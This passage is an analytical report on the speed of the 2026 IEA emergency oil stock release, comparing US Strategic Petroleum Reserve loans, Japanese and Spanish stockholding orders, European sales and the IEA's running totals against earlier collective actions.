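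One cause of the shortfall was a lack of borrowers. Companies took only 45.2 million of the first 86 million barrels (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds*, 2026), which traders found surprisingly low with oil above $100 a barrel (Bloomberg, *First US Oil Barrels From Emergency Release to Hit Market*, 2026). The department then offered smaller amounts, starting with 10 million barrels on 1 April (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Initiates Additional Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange*, 2026). It lent 8.5 million of those on 10 April (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Awards Contracts for 8.5 Million Barrels from SPR*, 2026) and another 26 million barrels on 17 April (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Awards New Contracts from Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Advancing Emergency Exchange*, 2026).

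On 30 April the Department of Energy (2026) made its largest offer, 92.5 million barrels. Companies took 53.3 million of them, the department announced on 11 May (*Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2026). That brought the total under contract to 133 million barrels after two months.

The terms of the loans may help explain the low take-up. Borrowers in the first round agreed to return 55 million barrels for the 45.2 million they received, or about 22 per cent more. Leaving aside storage, transport and interest, a borrower gains only if the price of oil has fallen by at least 18 per cent when the loan is due. In the May round the premium was 28 per cent, which requires a price fall of about 22 per cent. A refiner that expected prices to stay high had good reason to refuse a loan even if it could have used the crude. A buyer in an ordinary sale does not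 take this risk.

Oil under contract also moved slowly. By 11 May, companies had yet to collect about 45 million of the 80 million barrels they had borrowed in the earlier rounds. Deliveries had averaged about 670,000 barrels a day since 20 March, less than half the planned rate of 1.43 million. They rose to roughly a million a day after mid-April, so the reserve could pump faster than it had at first, but it may not have been able to reach the planned rate.

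Companies scheduled the deliveries themselves. After a hurricane in October, the Department of Energy authorised emergency loans of up to 2 million barrels each for ExxonMobil and BP. ExxonMobil's arrangement brought forward oil that it had already won, according to the department's *Energy Department Authorizes Strategic Petroleum Reserve Exchange to Address Supply Disruptions* (2026). At least some contracted oil could therefore have been delivered sooner than scheduled.

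Shipping law does not seem to have slowed the loans. The president had issued a limited Jones Act waiver, and the department told companies in its April and May award notices that they could use it. The waiver was narrower than the one in 2005, at least in name, but there is no sign that a shortage of American ships caused delays.

The longest delay came between May and October, when the department announced no further contract awards. On 10 June it offered 40 million barrels, with bids due five days later (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Issues RFP to Advance President Trump's 172-Million-Barrel Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2026). That notice gave the total awarded as "more than 133 million barrels". The total was the same on 29 September (Department of Energy, *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments*, 2026), so the June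 round had apparently added little or nothing. It is unclear whether companies failed to bid or the department disliked their terms.

The September notice offered 40 million barrels again. Bids were due on 6 October, and the department made the awards on 29 October, 171 days after the previous awards. The wait between the bid deadline and the awards was 23 days, compared with three in the first round in March. The planned 120 days of delivery would have ended in July, so the department had missed its timetable for the last 39 million barrels before it found companies to take them.

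The Department of Energy said that those awards "complete our commitment to release 172 million barrels" (*Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, October 2026). But only about 133 million barrels had left the reserve by mid-October, and deliveries for the final round were due in November and December.

The reserve held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, day 261, after falling by 3 million that week, according to EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026). It had fallen by about 145 million barrels since March, which is 84 per cent of the pledge if all of them were part of this release. The average fall since the first delivery was roughly 575,000 barrels a day, two-fifths of the planned rate.

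That left about 27 million barrels. Delivering them by the end of December would require releasing about 800,000 barrels a day, nearly twice the rate in the last week of November. The reserve released oil faster than that in the spring, so the target is achievable. Even if the reserve meets it, the last barrel would leave on about day 295. The United States authorised the release on day 0 and began delivery on day 9, so nearly all of the time went on finding borrowers and waiting for them to collect the oil.

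## Other countries: dated orders, agency sales and lowered obligations

Outside the United States, companies hold much of the emergency oil, and the order that lets them hold less is often the only step with a date. Japan and Spain publish these orders, so they are the best countries for measuring legal delay. Japan also releases crude that the government owns, so we can compare the two methods within one country. Germany, South Korea and Turkey provide a few dates from single collective actions.

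### How a lowered obligation takes effect

Japan's release of company stocks in March 2026 went through these steps:

1. On 11 March, the day of the IEA's announcement, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan would start releasing oil on 16 March, without waiting for the agency's formal approval. Reuters' *Japan to release part of oil reserves ahead of IEA-led decision* (2026) quotes the statement.
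2. On 16 March the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) cut the amount of oil that companies must hold from 70 days of domestic consumption to 55. It used a standing power in the Oil Stockpiling Act, according to METI's *Reduction of The Private Oil Stockpiling Obligation* (2026).
3. The government published the notice in its official gazette the same day, as Seo (2026), in *Japan to Begin Releasing Privately Held Oil Reserves on the 16th*, reported. Refiners and importers could then sell or refine whatever they held above 55 days, or keep it.
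4. The cut was to last one month. METI renewed it in April and again in May, when METI's *Lowered Private Oil Stockpiling Obligation to Be Maintained* (2026) gave 15 June as the new end date.

Once a cut expires, companies must hold the full amount again, so any company that has sold oil must replace it by then. A government that renews the cut month by month saves companies from restocking during the shortage but leaves them unsure how long they can hold smaller stocks.

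The order of 16 March covered 25.8 million barrels, according to the IEA. Companies may already have been free to sell much of that oil. Seo reports that they held 101 days of consumption at the end of 2025, when the law required 70. If all their imports had stopped, their stocks would have taken about a month to fall to the old minimum, and METI did not expect imports to drop sharply until late March. For an average company, the order may therefore have made no legal difference before late April. But some companies will have held much less than the average, and a refiner needs a margin above the minimum to keep its plant running, so the lower limit probably helped some of them sooner.

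Companies already had a surplus at the end of May 2022, when the requirement was down to 63 days and they held 87 days by the same legal measure. The figure comes from *令和４年度から令和８年度までの石油・ＬＰガス備蓄目標（案）について* (2022), slides on Japan's oil stock targets by METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy.

The order let companies sell more oil but did not oblige them to sell it or specify the customers, so METI relied on requests. On 12 March 2026 its energy agency asked refiners and importers to keep the country supplied. On 19 March, three days after the obligation fell, the agency asked them to supply customers outside their own sales networks, including new ones. METI's slides for a meeting of ministers, *中東情勢を踏まえた燃料油・石油製品の安定供給確保* (2026), also describe shortages that were dealt with one at a time. These occurred while the country as a whole had plenty of oil in its tanks. Officials found fuel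 oil for a manufacturer of catheters used in newborn care and restored diesel supplies to bus companies in Kyushu.

When a government lowers the stockholding obligation, companies draw on their stocks more readily if they are short of oil themselves. Japanese refiners had an obvious reason to do so in 2026, because they were losing cargoes from the Middle East, which normally supplies more than 90 per cent of the country's crude. They had much less reason in March 2022. The president of the oil industry's trade body told a press conference on 22 March, 12 days after the government had lowered the obligation, that supply in Japan was not tight and that the industry would cooperate with the release as far as it could. Petroleum Association of Japan's *杉森会長 記者会見 発言要旨* (2022) summarises his remarks.

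### Legal delay in Japan and Spain

Days in the table run from the IEA's decision. For Spain, the last column gives the date the government published the cabinet's agreement or issued the resolution to publish it. For Japan, it gives the first day of the lower requirement.

| Collective action | Country | National decision | Day | Publication or start | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Spain | Cabinet, planned for 24 June | 1 | 29 June | 6 |
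| March 2022 | Spain | Cabinet, 4 March | 3 | 5 March | 4 |
| March 2022 | Japan | Ministry, 10 March | 9 | 10 March | 9 |
| April 2022 | Spain | Cabinet, 17 May | 46 | 3 June | 63 |
| April 2022 | Japan | Ministry, 15 April | 14 | 16 April | 15 |
| March 2026 | Spain | Cabinet, 17 March | 6 | 19 March | 8 |
| March 2026 | Japan | Ministry, 16 March | 5 | 16 March | 5 |

Members agreed to the second release of 2022 on 1 April (IEA, 2022), so that is day 0 here. The agency did not announce the volumes until 7 April, and counting from then would shorten both countries' figures by six days.

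The national decision came within a week in four of the seven cases, which fits the IEA's general estimate of two to seven days. The three slower decisions were all made in 2022, and Spain's second was by far the slowest.

Spain ordered each release through an agreement of the Council of Ministers, the Spanish cabinet. In March 2022 the cabinet approved the release three days after the IEA's decision, and the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), published the agreement the next day in *Orden PCM/153/2022, de 4 de marzo* (2022). The agreement released 2 million barrels by lowering companies' stockholding obligation from 92 days to 89.4.

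The cabinet took 46 days to agree to the second action, and the gazette published the agreement 17 days later, on 3 June (BOE, 2022). Ministers needed further orders to put it into effect. The first was dated 16 June (BOE, 2022), and another, dated 27 July, completed the release on day 117 (BOE, 2022). The two actions together lowered the obligation by 7.8 days, according to *Memoria 2022*, the annual report of Spain's stockholding agency, CORES. The second accounted for 5.2 of those days, twice as much as the first.

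Spanish law can hardly explain a difference of 43 days between two cabinet decisions of the same kind. The government also showed in 2025 that it could act overnight. Spain lost its electricity supply on 28 April of that year, and the cabinet released oil stocks on 29 April to prevent fuel shortages. The gazette printed that agreement on 30 April, according to a later notice in BOE (2025). (The blackout had nothing to do with the IEA, and the release included the stockholding agency's own oil as well as the companies'.)

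More likely, Spain had no need to hurry in April 2022. The IEA had spread the second release over six months and expected members to act according to their stockholding systems and market needs. A government that started in June could still finish by October. The second cut was also twice the size of the first, which may have required more discussion with companies, though the much larger release of 2026 took the cabinet only six days.

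Japan, too, was slower in 2022 than in 2026, with the same legal power. In March 2022 a ministry official said refiners would release oil as soon as the "necessary procedures" were complete, according to Reuters' *Japan to Release 7.5 MMbbl of Oil Reserves in IEA-led Global Action*. Those procedures took until 10 March, when METI cut refiners' stockholding obligation from 70 days to 66. S&P Global's *Japan starts oil release from private petroleum reserves in IEA joint effort* (2022) reported that the cut would last until 8 April. That day, METI extended it to 8 October at the IEA's request. The obligation fell by another three days, to 63, on 16 April, according to The Japan Times (2022).

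The extension makes Japan's response to the second action look a little faster than the table suggests. S&P Global's *Japan to start releasing 6 mil barrels private oil reserves* (2022) dates the extension to 8 April, seven days after members agreed to the second release. It kept available 7.5 million barrels that companies would otherwise have had to hold again. The new volume did not follow until day 15, the deadline in the IEA's Initial Contingency Response Plan. If that deadline applied to the April decision, Spain missed it by a month, apparently without consequences.

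Governments also have some warning before day 0. In 2011 the IEA gave members 48 hours to agree to the release before it told the public, according to Glick's *A Look at the IEA 2011 Release of Strategic Oil Reserves*, a paper for the French research institute IFRI. This helps explain why Spain was ready so quickly. On 23 June, the day of the announcement, the Ministerio de Industria, Turismo y Comercio said that its minister, Miguel Sebastián, would take the proposal to the cabinet the next day. Officials had presumably started drafting it before the announcement, so a legal delay of one day may have involved about three days of work.

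In 2026 Spain divided its release into phases, so a single date is less informative. On 17 March the cabinet authorised the release of up to 11.5 million barrels, or 12.3 days of national consumption. The first phase covered only four days of consumption, to reach the market over 15 days, and later phases would depend on events, according to the energy ministry's press release, MITECO's *El Gobierno autoriza liberar hasta 11,5 millones de barriles de petróleo* (2026). The ministry published the agreement two days later in MITECO's *Resolución de 19 de marzo de 2026* (2026). The stockholding agency's web page, CORES's *Release for consumption*, also describes a temporary cut equal to four days. Four days of consumption is about 3.7 million barrels, less than a third of the pledge. For the rest, the six days in the table measure only the time to authorisation, because the government had not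 yet ordered later phases.

### The day of the order or the day the oil moves

The reported start dates of Japan's 2022 and 2026 stock releases don't show when any oil left storage. METI's slides state that the release of company stocks "began" on 16 March 2026, the day the stockholding obligation was lowered. News agencies date releases the same way. In 2022, S&P Global reported that Japan had started releasing 7.5 million barrels on 10 March, the day of the order.

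The IEA points out that company stocks are already in the supply chain, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two days as nearly the same. Nobody has to hold a tender, sign a special contract or send a tanker to a remote storage site, and a refiner could in principle process more crude on the afternoon of the order. The physical delay for company stocks is therefore probably close to zero.

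But this only gives the earliest day the oil could move. Glick describes why companies might have waited in 2011. European stocks of refined products were already high, and futures prices were higher for later months than for the next one, so a company could expect to earn more by holding its fuel. Lowering the obligation leaves companies free to wait and doesn't reduce their incentive to do so.

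Measuring what companies did is hard even with good data. A refiner might respond to the order by buying one cargo fewer and running down its tanks. That would add to world supply, because the cargo would go to someone else, but the refiner's recorded deliveries would not change.

Japan's stock figures for early 2022 don't show clearly how quickly companies took up the government's release. Company stocks fell by about 7 million barrels in March, going by the monthly totals that S&P Global reported, and the government had just released 7.5 million. If the release caused the whole fall, companies took up almost all of it within three weeks. But much of the fall might have happened anyway, because the same stocks had fallen nearly as fast before any release, by about 13 million barrels in January and February.

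The end date of a lowered obligation is even less helpful. Japan's cut of March 2022 was to last 30 days but ended on 30 April 2024, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *エネルギー白書2025* (2025), the government's annual energy report. That was 782 days after it began and about ten months after the IEA's Governing Board closed the collective action in June 2023. It seems very unlikely that companies needed two years to sell a few days' worth of oil. In 2011 France likewise extended its lower obligation until December, although the IEA had asked for the oil within 30 days.

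The choice of definition can also make one country look better than another. In July 2011 the IEA (2011) published a table of what each member had made available. It lists 12 contributing countries, so the figure of eight given earlier is too low. The table gives tender results for public stocks and, for company stocks, estimates of the extra oil that companies could use once their obligation had fallen. It shows 3 million barrels for Britain and 2.77 million for Germany. The German figure is oil that buyers had agreed to take, out of 4.2 million barrels offered, while the British figure is oil that companies had permission to sell. If Britain had counted only what companies sold because of the order, its figure could have been anywhere between zero and 3 million.

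The date of the order can therefore be used to measure legal delay, but not how long delivery took. For company stocks, the date of first delivery should stay blank unless someone has tracked the oil. Such tracking is possible, at least roughly. The Spanish agency CORES wrote in its report for 2022 that it had monitored how the released stocks reached consumers and kept the energy ministry informed. If other countries' agencies did the same and published the results, company stocks would be much easier to compare with government sales.

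### Sales in Germany, South Korea and Turkey

Germany's stockholding agency, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), sells its oil to companies, so its sales figures show how much of a release they have bought. On 4 July 2011, day 11 of the collective action, the agency said it had sold 63 per cent of the 4.2 million barrels it had offered. A spokesman called interest in the sale "restrained", according to Arab News. A week later, the IEA's table listed a German total of 2.77 million barrels, or 66 per cent of the offer.

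The dates of the tender are less certain. Glick cites a Reuters article of 30 June headlined "Germany to sell heavy Iran crude via IEA tender", so EBV was probably still looking for buyers on day 7, and it had a result by day 11. The American department had published a list of apparently successful bidders by about day 7 but awarded its contracts only on day 18. The German agency seems to have sold its oil at about the same speed as the Americans, though it had far less to sell. The dates when buyers collected the oil are missing, so the German sale provides no evidence on physical delay.

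Glick blames the low take-up on the kind of crude that Germany offered. The war in Libya had cut supplies of light, low-sulphur crude, but EBV's crude was mostly heavy oil from the Middle East, which many European refineries could not easily use instead. The IEA had recommended that members release light, low-sulphur crude, and the United States did so.

The figures only partly support this explanation. Glick writes that half of the German offer was crude and half was refined products, which makes about 2.1 million barrels of each. According to the IEA's table, buyers took 1.62 million barrels of the crude and 1.15 million of the products.

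| Germany, 2011 | Offered (million barrels) | Sold (million barrels) | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | About 2.1 | 1.62 | 77% |
| Refined products | About 2.1 | 1.15 | 55% |
| Total | 4.2 | 2.77 | 66% |

The unpopular crude sold better than the petrol and diesel, and products made up about two-thirds of the unsold oil. The split of the offer between crude and products is approximate, but only a large error would reverse this result. Europe's high product stocks, which Glick mentions when discussing company stocks, probably mattered more for the German sale than the quality of the crude.

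Germany's government also had doubts about the release. A French official said in July 2011 that Germany and Italy had not been much in favour of it, according to SweetCrudeReports' *Germany, Italy resist second IEA oil release* (2011). These doubts are unlikely to have reduced take-up, because oil companies decided how much to buy. The doubts could have affected what EBV offered and at what price, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

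South Korea gave the quickest response of any country outside the United States in 2005. The IEA gave notice of the release after Hurricane Katrina at 19:00 Paris time on 2 September, when it was already 02:00 on Saturday 3 September in Seoul. The Korean energy ministry announced that Saturday that it would release 96,000 barrels a day from the national reserve for 30 days, or 2.88 million barrels in all, according to Scoop's *Korea to release oil to help cope with Hurricane Katrina*. The ministry said the IEA had asked for too little oil to endanger Korea's own supply, which must have made the decision easier. The announcement gives no date for a tender or a first delivery, so the decision on day 1 doesn't show whether oil moved that week or a month later.

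Turkey, unusually, released company stocks through something like a sale. On 4 July 2011 IEA officials said that the Turkish refiner Tüpraş would sell the country's share of about 1 million barrels, and that the oil would probably be available later that week. If Tüpraş kept to that plan, the oil was available by day 17. The IEA still classed it as industry stocks. Naming one company and one volume gives outsiders a date they can check, even when the company owns the oil.

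### Japan's two routes

Japan met its share of the 1991, 2005 and 2011 releases entirely from company stocks. In the second release of 2022, it sold government crude under its stockpiling law for the first time, 44 years after it began building the national reserve. It released a much larger volume from that reserve in 2026.

In both years, companies were allowed to release oil before any national crude was delivered. In 2022 the lower obligation took effect on day 15, while the earliest possible delivery of national crude was on day 80. In 2026 the lower obligation took effect on day 5, and the first national crude moved on day 15. The gap therefore shrank from at least 65 days to ten. Because the company dates mark when companies were allowed to release oil, not when they delivered it, the real gap in deliveries could be smaller, or national crude could even have arrived first.

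The dates of the national releases are firmer, and they show where the time went.

| Stage, national crude | Second action of 2022 (days) | 2026 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA decision to sale notice (2022) or release decision (2026) | 21 | 5 |
| Notice or decision to choice of buyers | 18 | 8 |
| Choice of buyers to first delivery | At least 41 | 2 |
| Total | At least 80 | 15 |

In 2022 METI opened the sale on 22 April with a notice for 4.78 million barrels and set three tenders for 10 May, according to S&P Global (2022). Buyers could collect their crude between 20 June and 30 September at two of the storage sites, and between 11 August and 17 September at the third, Kamigoto. METI sold all of the oil in these tenders. It then announced another 4.72 million barrels for sale on 10 June, with delivery between 20 July and 30 September (S&P Global, 2022). Officials were still selling national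 oil in July, and the last delivery could have come as late as day 182.

METI apparently kept its usual six weeks between tender and delivery for the emergency sales, perhaps because refiners arrange their crude supplies that far ahead. Japan regularly sells some of its reserve to replace heavier crude with lighter grades. It held a tender for one such sale on 9 March 2022, and delivery began 42 days later, on 20 April. In the two emergency rounds, the gap was 41 days and 40 days.

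(The sale of 9 March can mislead anyone looking for a quick Japanese response to the first IEA action, since it took place on day 8. METI had brought forward a sale that it was already planning, and it had held a similar one in February, before Russia invaded Ukraine. The oil was not part of Japan's IEA pledge.)

On 16 March 2026 Japan's METI decided to release about a month's supply of national crude. *Release of National Crude Oil Stockpiles* (2026), which METI published on 24 March, put the amount at roughly 8.5 million kilolitres, or 53 million barrels, from 11 storage sites. It also named the recipients, the refiners ENEOS, Idemitsu Kosan, Cosmo Oil and Taiyo Oil. There is no sign of a public tender like those of 2022. METI seems to have assigned the crude directly to companies that needed it, and had probably been talking to them for some time before the notice.

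Crude began to leave the Kikuma base in western Japan two days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Begins 1st Release of State Oil Reserves in 4 Years* (2026). Other sites followed in stages. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *国家備蓄原油の放出を行いました* (2026) lists all 11 sites as releasing oil from 26 March, but METI's slides give 27 March as the start date at Shirashima, so the agency's list is probably not exact for each site. At Shirashima, the oil left by sea after workers connected a loading arm to a tanker.

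This comparison is the best evidence from outside the United States that the first barrel can be moved with little physical delay. In 2026, Japan was moving oil ten days after deciding to release it, so most of the 80 or more days in 2022 went to drafting notices, holding tenders and waiting for delivery dates that suited the buyers. Volume did not slow the start either, because the 2026 release was more than five times as large as the 2022 one.

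GMT8 Press' *Japan releases about 80 million barrels of oil reserves starting today* (2026) instead attributes the later start of national crude to the time needed to carry the oil from storage bases to refineries. That trip does delay the oil's arrival, and company stocks avoid it. But it begins only when the crude leaves the base, so it can't explain why no crude left before 26 March 2026. Finding tankers and matching each site to a refinery may explain some of the wait.

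Japan's circumstances also differed between the two years. In 2022 it had enough oil and was helping to calm a world market, but in 2026 its own refineries were about to run short, so refiners had a strong reason to take the crude on the first possible day. Officials had also carried out one national sale by then, and in July 2022 the energy agency had proposed a review of that release, covering the types of crude in the reserve, the location of the sites and the means of supply. Fear of a shortage probably contributed more to the improvement than experience did, though it is hard to separate the two.

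Japan had a third source in 2026, joint stocks. These belong to the national oil companies of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which keep crude in Japanese tanks on condition that Japanese companies have first claim on it in a crisis. The release of about six days' worth is also dated 26 March in METI's slides, so foreign ownership apparently caused no extra delay.

The government then adjusted its plans. On 15 April METI announced the release of a further 20 days' supply of national crude from early May (*Second Round Release of National Petroleum Reserves*, 2026), and it confirmed the plan on 24 April (*Second Release of National Crude Oil Stockpiles*, 2026). On 15 May the government dropped a third release scheduled for that month because refiners had found other suppliers for much of the missing crude. Japan's March pledge to the IEA included 54 million barrels of public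 stocks, about the size of the first release alone, so the second seems to have gone beyond the pledge. Japan's completion date for 2026 could therefore be the end of the pledged deliveries or the end of all emergency deliveries, which may be weeks apart.

### Countries without a timeline

Most IEA members are missing from these timelines. Britain, Italy, Australia and New Zealand have no dated entry here for any action since 2005. South Korea has one only for 2005, and Germany and Turkey have one only for 2011. Japan's orders of 2005 and 2011 and Spain's of 2005 are also missing. A missing date does not show whether a government was slow, or whether it published an order at the time.

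The pledges of March 2026 indicate what records each country could have. Britain planned to provide 14 million barrels, Italy 10 million and Australia 4.8 million, all from company stocks, so their public records probably end with the order. Germany pledged 19.5 million barrels of public stocks, so EBV should have dates for its offers, sales and deliveries. South Korea pledged 22.5 million barrels and had not yet told the IEA how much would come from the government.

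New Zealand pledged 1.6 million barrels of public stocks, most of it crude. If it still relies on tickets, which give it the right to buy oil in a crisis, the oil may be in another country. New Zealand's first delivery would then depend on the seller's records as well as its own.

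## What the IEA's own totals show about completion

The IEA's totals cover releases by all its members, including the many that have published no dates of their own. The IEA reports the size of each pledge, occasional counts of the oil released and the date the Governing Board ended the action, but not the day the last pledged barrel reached a buyer.

| Collective action | Pledge (million barrels) | Planned period | Released (million barrels) | Board ends the action |
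|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 60 | 30 days | About 50 | 22 December 2005 (day 111) |
| June 2011 | 60 | 30 days | About 60 | 15 September 2011 (day 84) |
| March and April 2022 | 62.7 and 120 | Through October 2022 | No reliable count | June 2023 |
| March 2026 | 400, then 426 | No common period | 349 by 13 November (day 247) | Still running |

The 2005 figure for oil released is an estimate from take-up rates.

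### The 30-day plans of 2005 and 2011

After Hurricane Katrina, members agreed to offer 60 million barrels over 30 days. According to the IEA, they first committed 2.1 million barrels a day, with 94 per cent coming from stocks and 3 per cent each from lower consumption and extra production. North America contributed 52 per cent of the total, Europe 30 per cent and the Pacific members 18 per cent.

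The plan set a period for offering the oil but none for delivering it. The United States had offered half of the total by day 4, but the first barrel it sold didn't leave storage until day 24. After Hurricane Rita, the IEA (2005) announced that its Governing Board had agreed to keep any oil not yet taken on offer, so the release no longer had a fixed end.

The action ended on 22 December. Claude Mandil, then the agency's executive director, credited the release, lower demand than expected, flexible refineries around the world and extra output from producing countries. According to the IEA, nearly all of the barrels reached the market "through the use of stocks and increased indigenous production". This could mean that members supplied nearly all of the 60 million barrels, or only that stocks and production accounted for nearly all of what they supplied.

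The second reading fits the later figures better. The IEA (2011) reported that buyers took 73 per cent of the public stocks offered in the Katrina release. The United States and South Korea alone had offered about 33 million barrels of public stocks, so at least 9 million barrels went unsold. The release therefore supplied at most about 51 million barrels, and that total includes oil that companies were allowed to sell but may have kept.

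The 73 per cent must also include the American loans. American buyers took only 11 million of the 30 million barrels in the government's sale, so take-up without the loans would have been at most about 68 per cent, even if every other barrel in the plan had been public oil and had been sold.

In 2011 members again planned to release 60 million barrels over 30 days. At the end of the 30 days, the agency's staff found the action incomplete, with much of the oil "only now entering the physical market" (IEA, 2011). Buyers took the public stocks during July and August. The Board ended the action at its regular meeting on 14 and 15 September, with 38 million barrels from public stocks and 22 million from lowered obligations. Take-up of public stocks had by then risen to 97 per cent.

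The United States had made its last delivery by 2 September, so the Board may have waited for its next scheduled meeting. In that case the release lasted about 70 days, still more than twice the planned period. The oil arrived late in 2011, and some of it never arrived in 2005, though governments could argue that they kept to the plan in both years because they offered the oil promptly.

### The six-month release of 2022

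The second action of 2022 was planned to be slow. According to the IEA, members committed 120 million barrels over six months, about half of it from the United States. That averages roughly 660,000 barrels a day, a third of the rate planned in 2005 and 2011.

The United States was also selling more oil than it had pledged. The IEA expected about 240 million barrels of emergency oil to reach the market over those six months, twice the amount in the collective action. A buyer of American government crude that summer could not have known whether a given barrel was part of the IEA release, and this made no difference to the market.

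Countries pledged 182.7 million barrels across the two actions of 2022, about three-quarters of it from public stocks, according to the IEA. The only figure for the outcome is in Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026), which puts the 2022 release at 183 million barrels, the same as the pledge rounded to the nearest million. Buyers did not take all the oil offered in 2005 or, by a small margin, in 2011, so Bloomberg's figure is more likely to be the pledge repeated than a separate count.

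The closing date isn't a reliable measure of when the oil moved either, since it could be weeks too early or months too late. The Board ended the action in June 2023, about eight months after the planned end of deliveries, and there is no sign that oil was still leaving storage throughout that time. In 1991 the Board closed the action 25 days before the last American shipment, and in 2011 it closed the action about two weeks after the last American delivery.

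### Pledges and counts in 2026

On 11 March 2026 all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The IEA said the timeframe would be "appropriate to the national circumstances" of each country, so there was no common deadline.

Members had submitted plans for about 412 million barrels by 15 March. Those in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of the month, according to the IEA. The total had grown to 426 million by 19 March. The IEA listed 280 million barrels from public stocks, 119 million from companies' obligated stocks and 28 million from higher production, nearly all of it Canadian. (The parts add up to 427 million because of rounding.)

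Higher production takes nothing out of storage, so the pledge to release stocks was 399 million barrels. On day 8, seven countries, including France, South Korea and the Netherlands, still had not said how much of their share of this, 47 million barrels in total, would come from governments and how much from companies.

The table compares the agency's running totals with the 399 million barrels. Each date is the day the agency gave the total, which may be some days older.

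| Date in 2026 | Day | Released (million barrels) | Share of stock pledge | Average since previous count (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 63 | 164 | 41% | 2.6 |
| 3 October | 206 | 325 | 81% | 1.1 |
| 15 October | 218 | 330 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 13 November | 247 | 349 | 87% | 0.7 |

The May figure comes from Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026), which also reports that releases sped up in April. Analysts had warned in March that the daily pace would matter at least as much as the total. IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* gives the example of 100 million barrels in a month, or 3.3 million a day. Members averaged about a fifth less than that over the first nine weeks, but they still released nearly three times as much oil as in the entire 2011 action. The 2026 release has therefore lasted longer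 partly because it is so much bigger.

The early oil came mostly from outside the United States. By 11 May the American reserve had delivered about 35 million barrels, a fifth of its pledge. Subtracting that from the IEA's total leaves about 129 million barrels for the other countries, or 57 per cent of what they had pledged from stocks. By mid-October the gap had narrowed, with the United States at about 77 per cent and the others at about 87 per cent.

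Part of the others' lead may come from how the agency counts. If it counted company oil as soon as governments lowered the stockholding obligation, as it did in 2011, up to 119 million barrels could have entered the total within weeks, whether or not companies had sold them. The November figures fit this explanation. According to a Reuters article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, public stocks made up at least 85 per cent of the 71 million barrels still to come, which leaves at most 11 million barrels of company oil. But the figures would look the same if companies had sold the other 108 million barrels quickly.

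### The decisions to speed up in October

By the autumn, diesel prices were at record highs in many countries. Abnett and Hansen (2026) report in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other governments put more diesel on the market. The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies that all belong to the IEA, responded on 2 October by promising a coordinated release of 100 million barrels over four months, with a "substantial" amount of diesel in the first 20 days (WAM, *G7 to release 100 million barrels from energy stocks through IEA*, 2026).

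The 100 million barrels the G7 announced may include oil already promised, although the announcement sounded like a new release. The IEA said the next day that members had released 325 million of the 400 million barrels promised in March, and the G7 had not explained whether its 100 million included the remaining 75 million (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The leaders' statement suggested that it did, since they wrote that they would "implement our commitments". Free Press Journal's *G7 To Release 100 Million Barrels Of Emergency Oil, Diesel Stocks* (2026) also described the release as carrying out what remained of the March agreement. The leaders asked the IEA to monitor how members were carrying out those commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *G7 accelerates oil release as market crisis sparks diesel shortages* (2026).

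IEA members backed the faster release on 7 October, agreeing to complete it "as soon as possible" and to prioritise diesel where they could, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). Analysts and some governments doubted that this meant 100 million barrels of additional oil, and a document described in Euronews' *G7’s 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) supports that doubt. It presents the G7 announcement as a way to speed up and finish the March release, not as a pledge of another 100 million barrels on top of the original 400 million.

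About a quarter of the 100 million barrels appears to have been additional. Adding the 100 million to the 325 million already released gives 425 million, which is 25 million more than members had announced in March. According to Xinhua, the Board explained the difference on 15 October by saying that some countries had released more than they had pledged and others intended to. A month later the agency forecast a final total of about 420 million, which would reduce the extra oil to about 20 million.

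The 425 million barrels are probably close to the 426 million on the March list only by coincidence, because that list included 28 million barrels of production, while the October figures appear to cover stocks alone. The Board's own explanation of the 425 million is therefore better than the alternative, that members were only completing the March list.

Speeding up had little visible effect on the overall daily rate. According to Reuters, the 71 million barrels due by late February 2027 are nearly twice what members drew in September and October. But they are spread over about four months instead of two, so the daily rate would be much the same. The Russian news site Lenta.ru gives the planned rate as about 600,000 barrels a day, roughly half the average between mid-May and early October.

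Releases may have been faster in October than in September. The count rose by 24 million barrels between 3 October and the November report, which could be two-thirds of the two-month total if the report covers oil released up to the end of October. Releases might also have slowed further without the political pressure. Still, members were already falling behind the G7's timetable. Four months from 2 October would end in early February, but by mid-November the schedule ran to the end of February.

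Diesel shows the same pattern. More than 20 million barrels remained to be released on 15 October, according to *IEA says total oil stock release will exceed 400 million barrels* (Crellin and Landauro, 2026). In November, about 15 million remained, almost all from French and German public stocks, so members had probably released 5 million or slightly more since then. They planned to release 4 to 5 million a month until the end of January, and less in February. The G7 never defined a "substantial" early release, but most of the diesel was clearly going to arrive after the first 20 days.

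The wider shortage had begun to ease by then. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that world supply exceeded demand in October for the first time since the war began. The IEA still considered the diesel important as a stopgap until refineries recovered. The remaining crude, which made up more than half of the 71 million barrels, would be less useful than in the summer.

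### Delay or planned pace

A release can take a long time because something delays it or because governments chose to spread it out. For the 2026 release, the reason differs between the United States and Europe, which account for nearly all of the oil still to be released.

Deliveries from the American reserve should have ended in July, but in November the IEA still expected 37 million barrels from it, just over half of the 71 million. That implies about 135 million barrels had already left, close to the drop of 133 million that the reserve's records show by mid-October.

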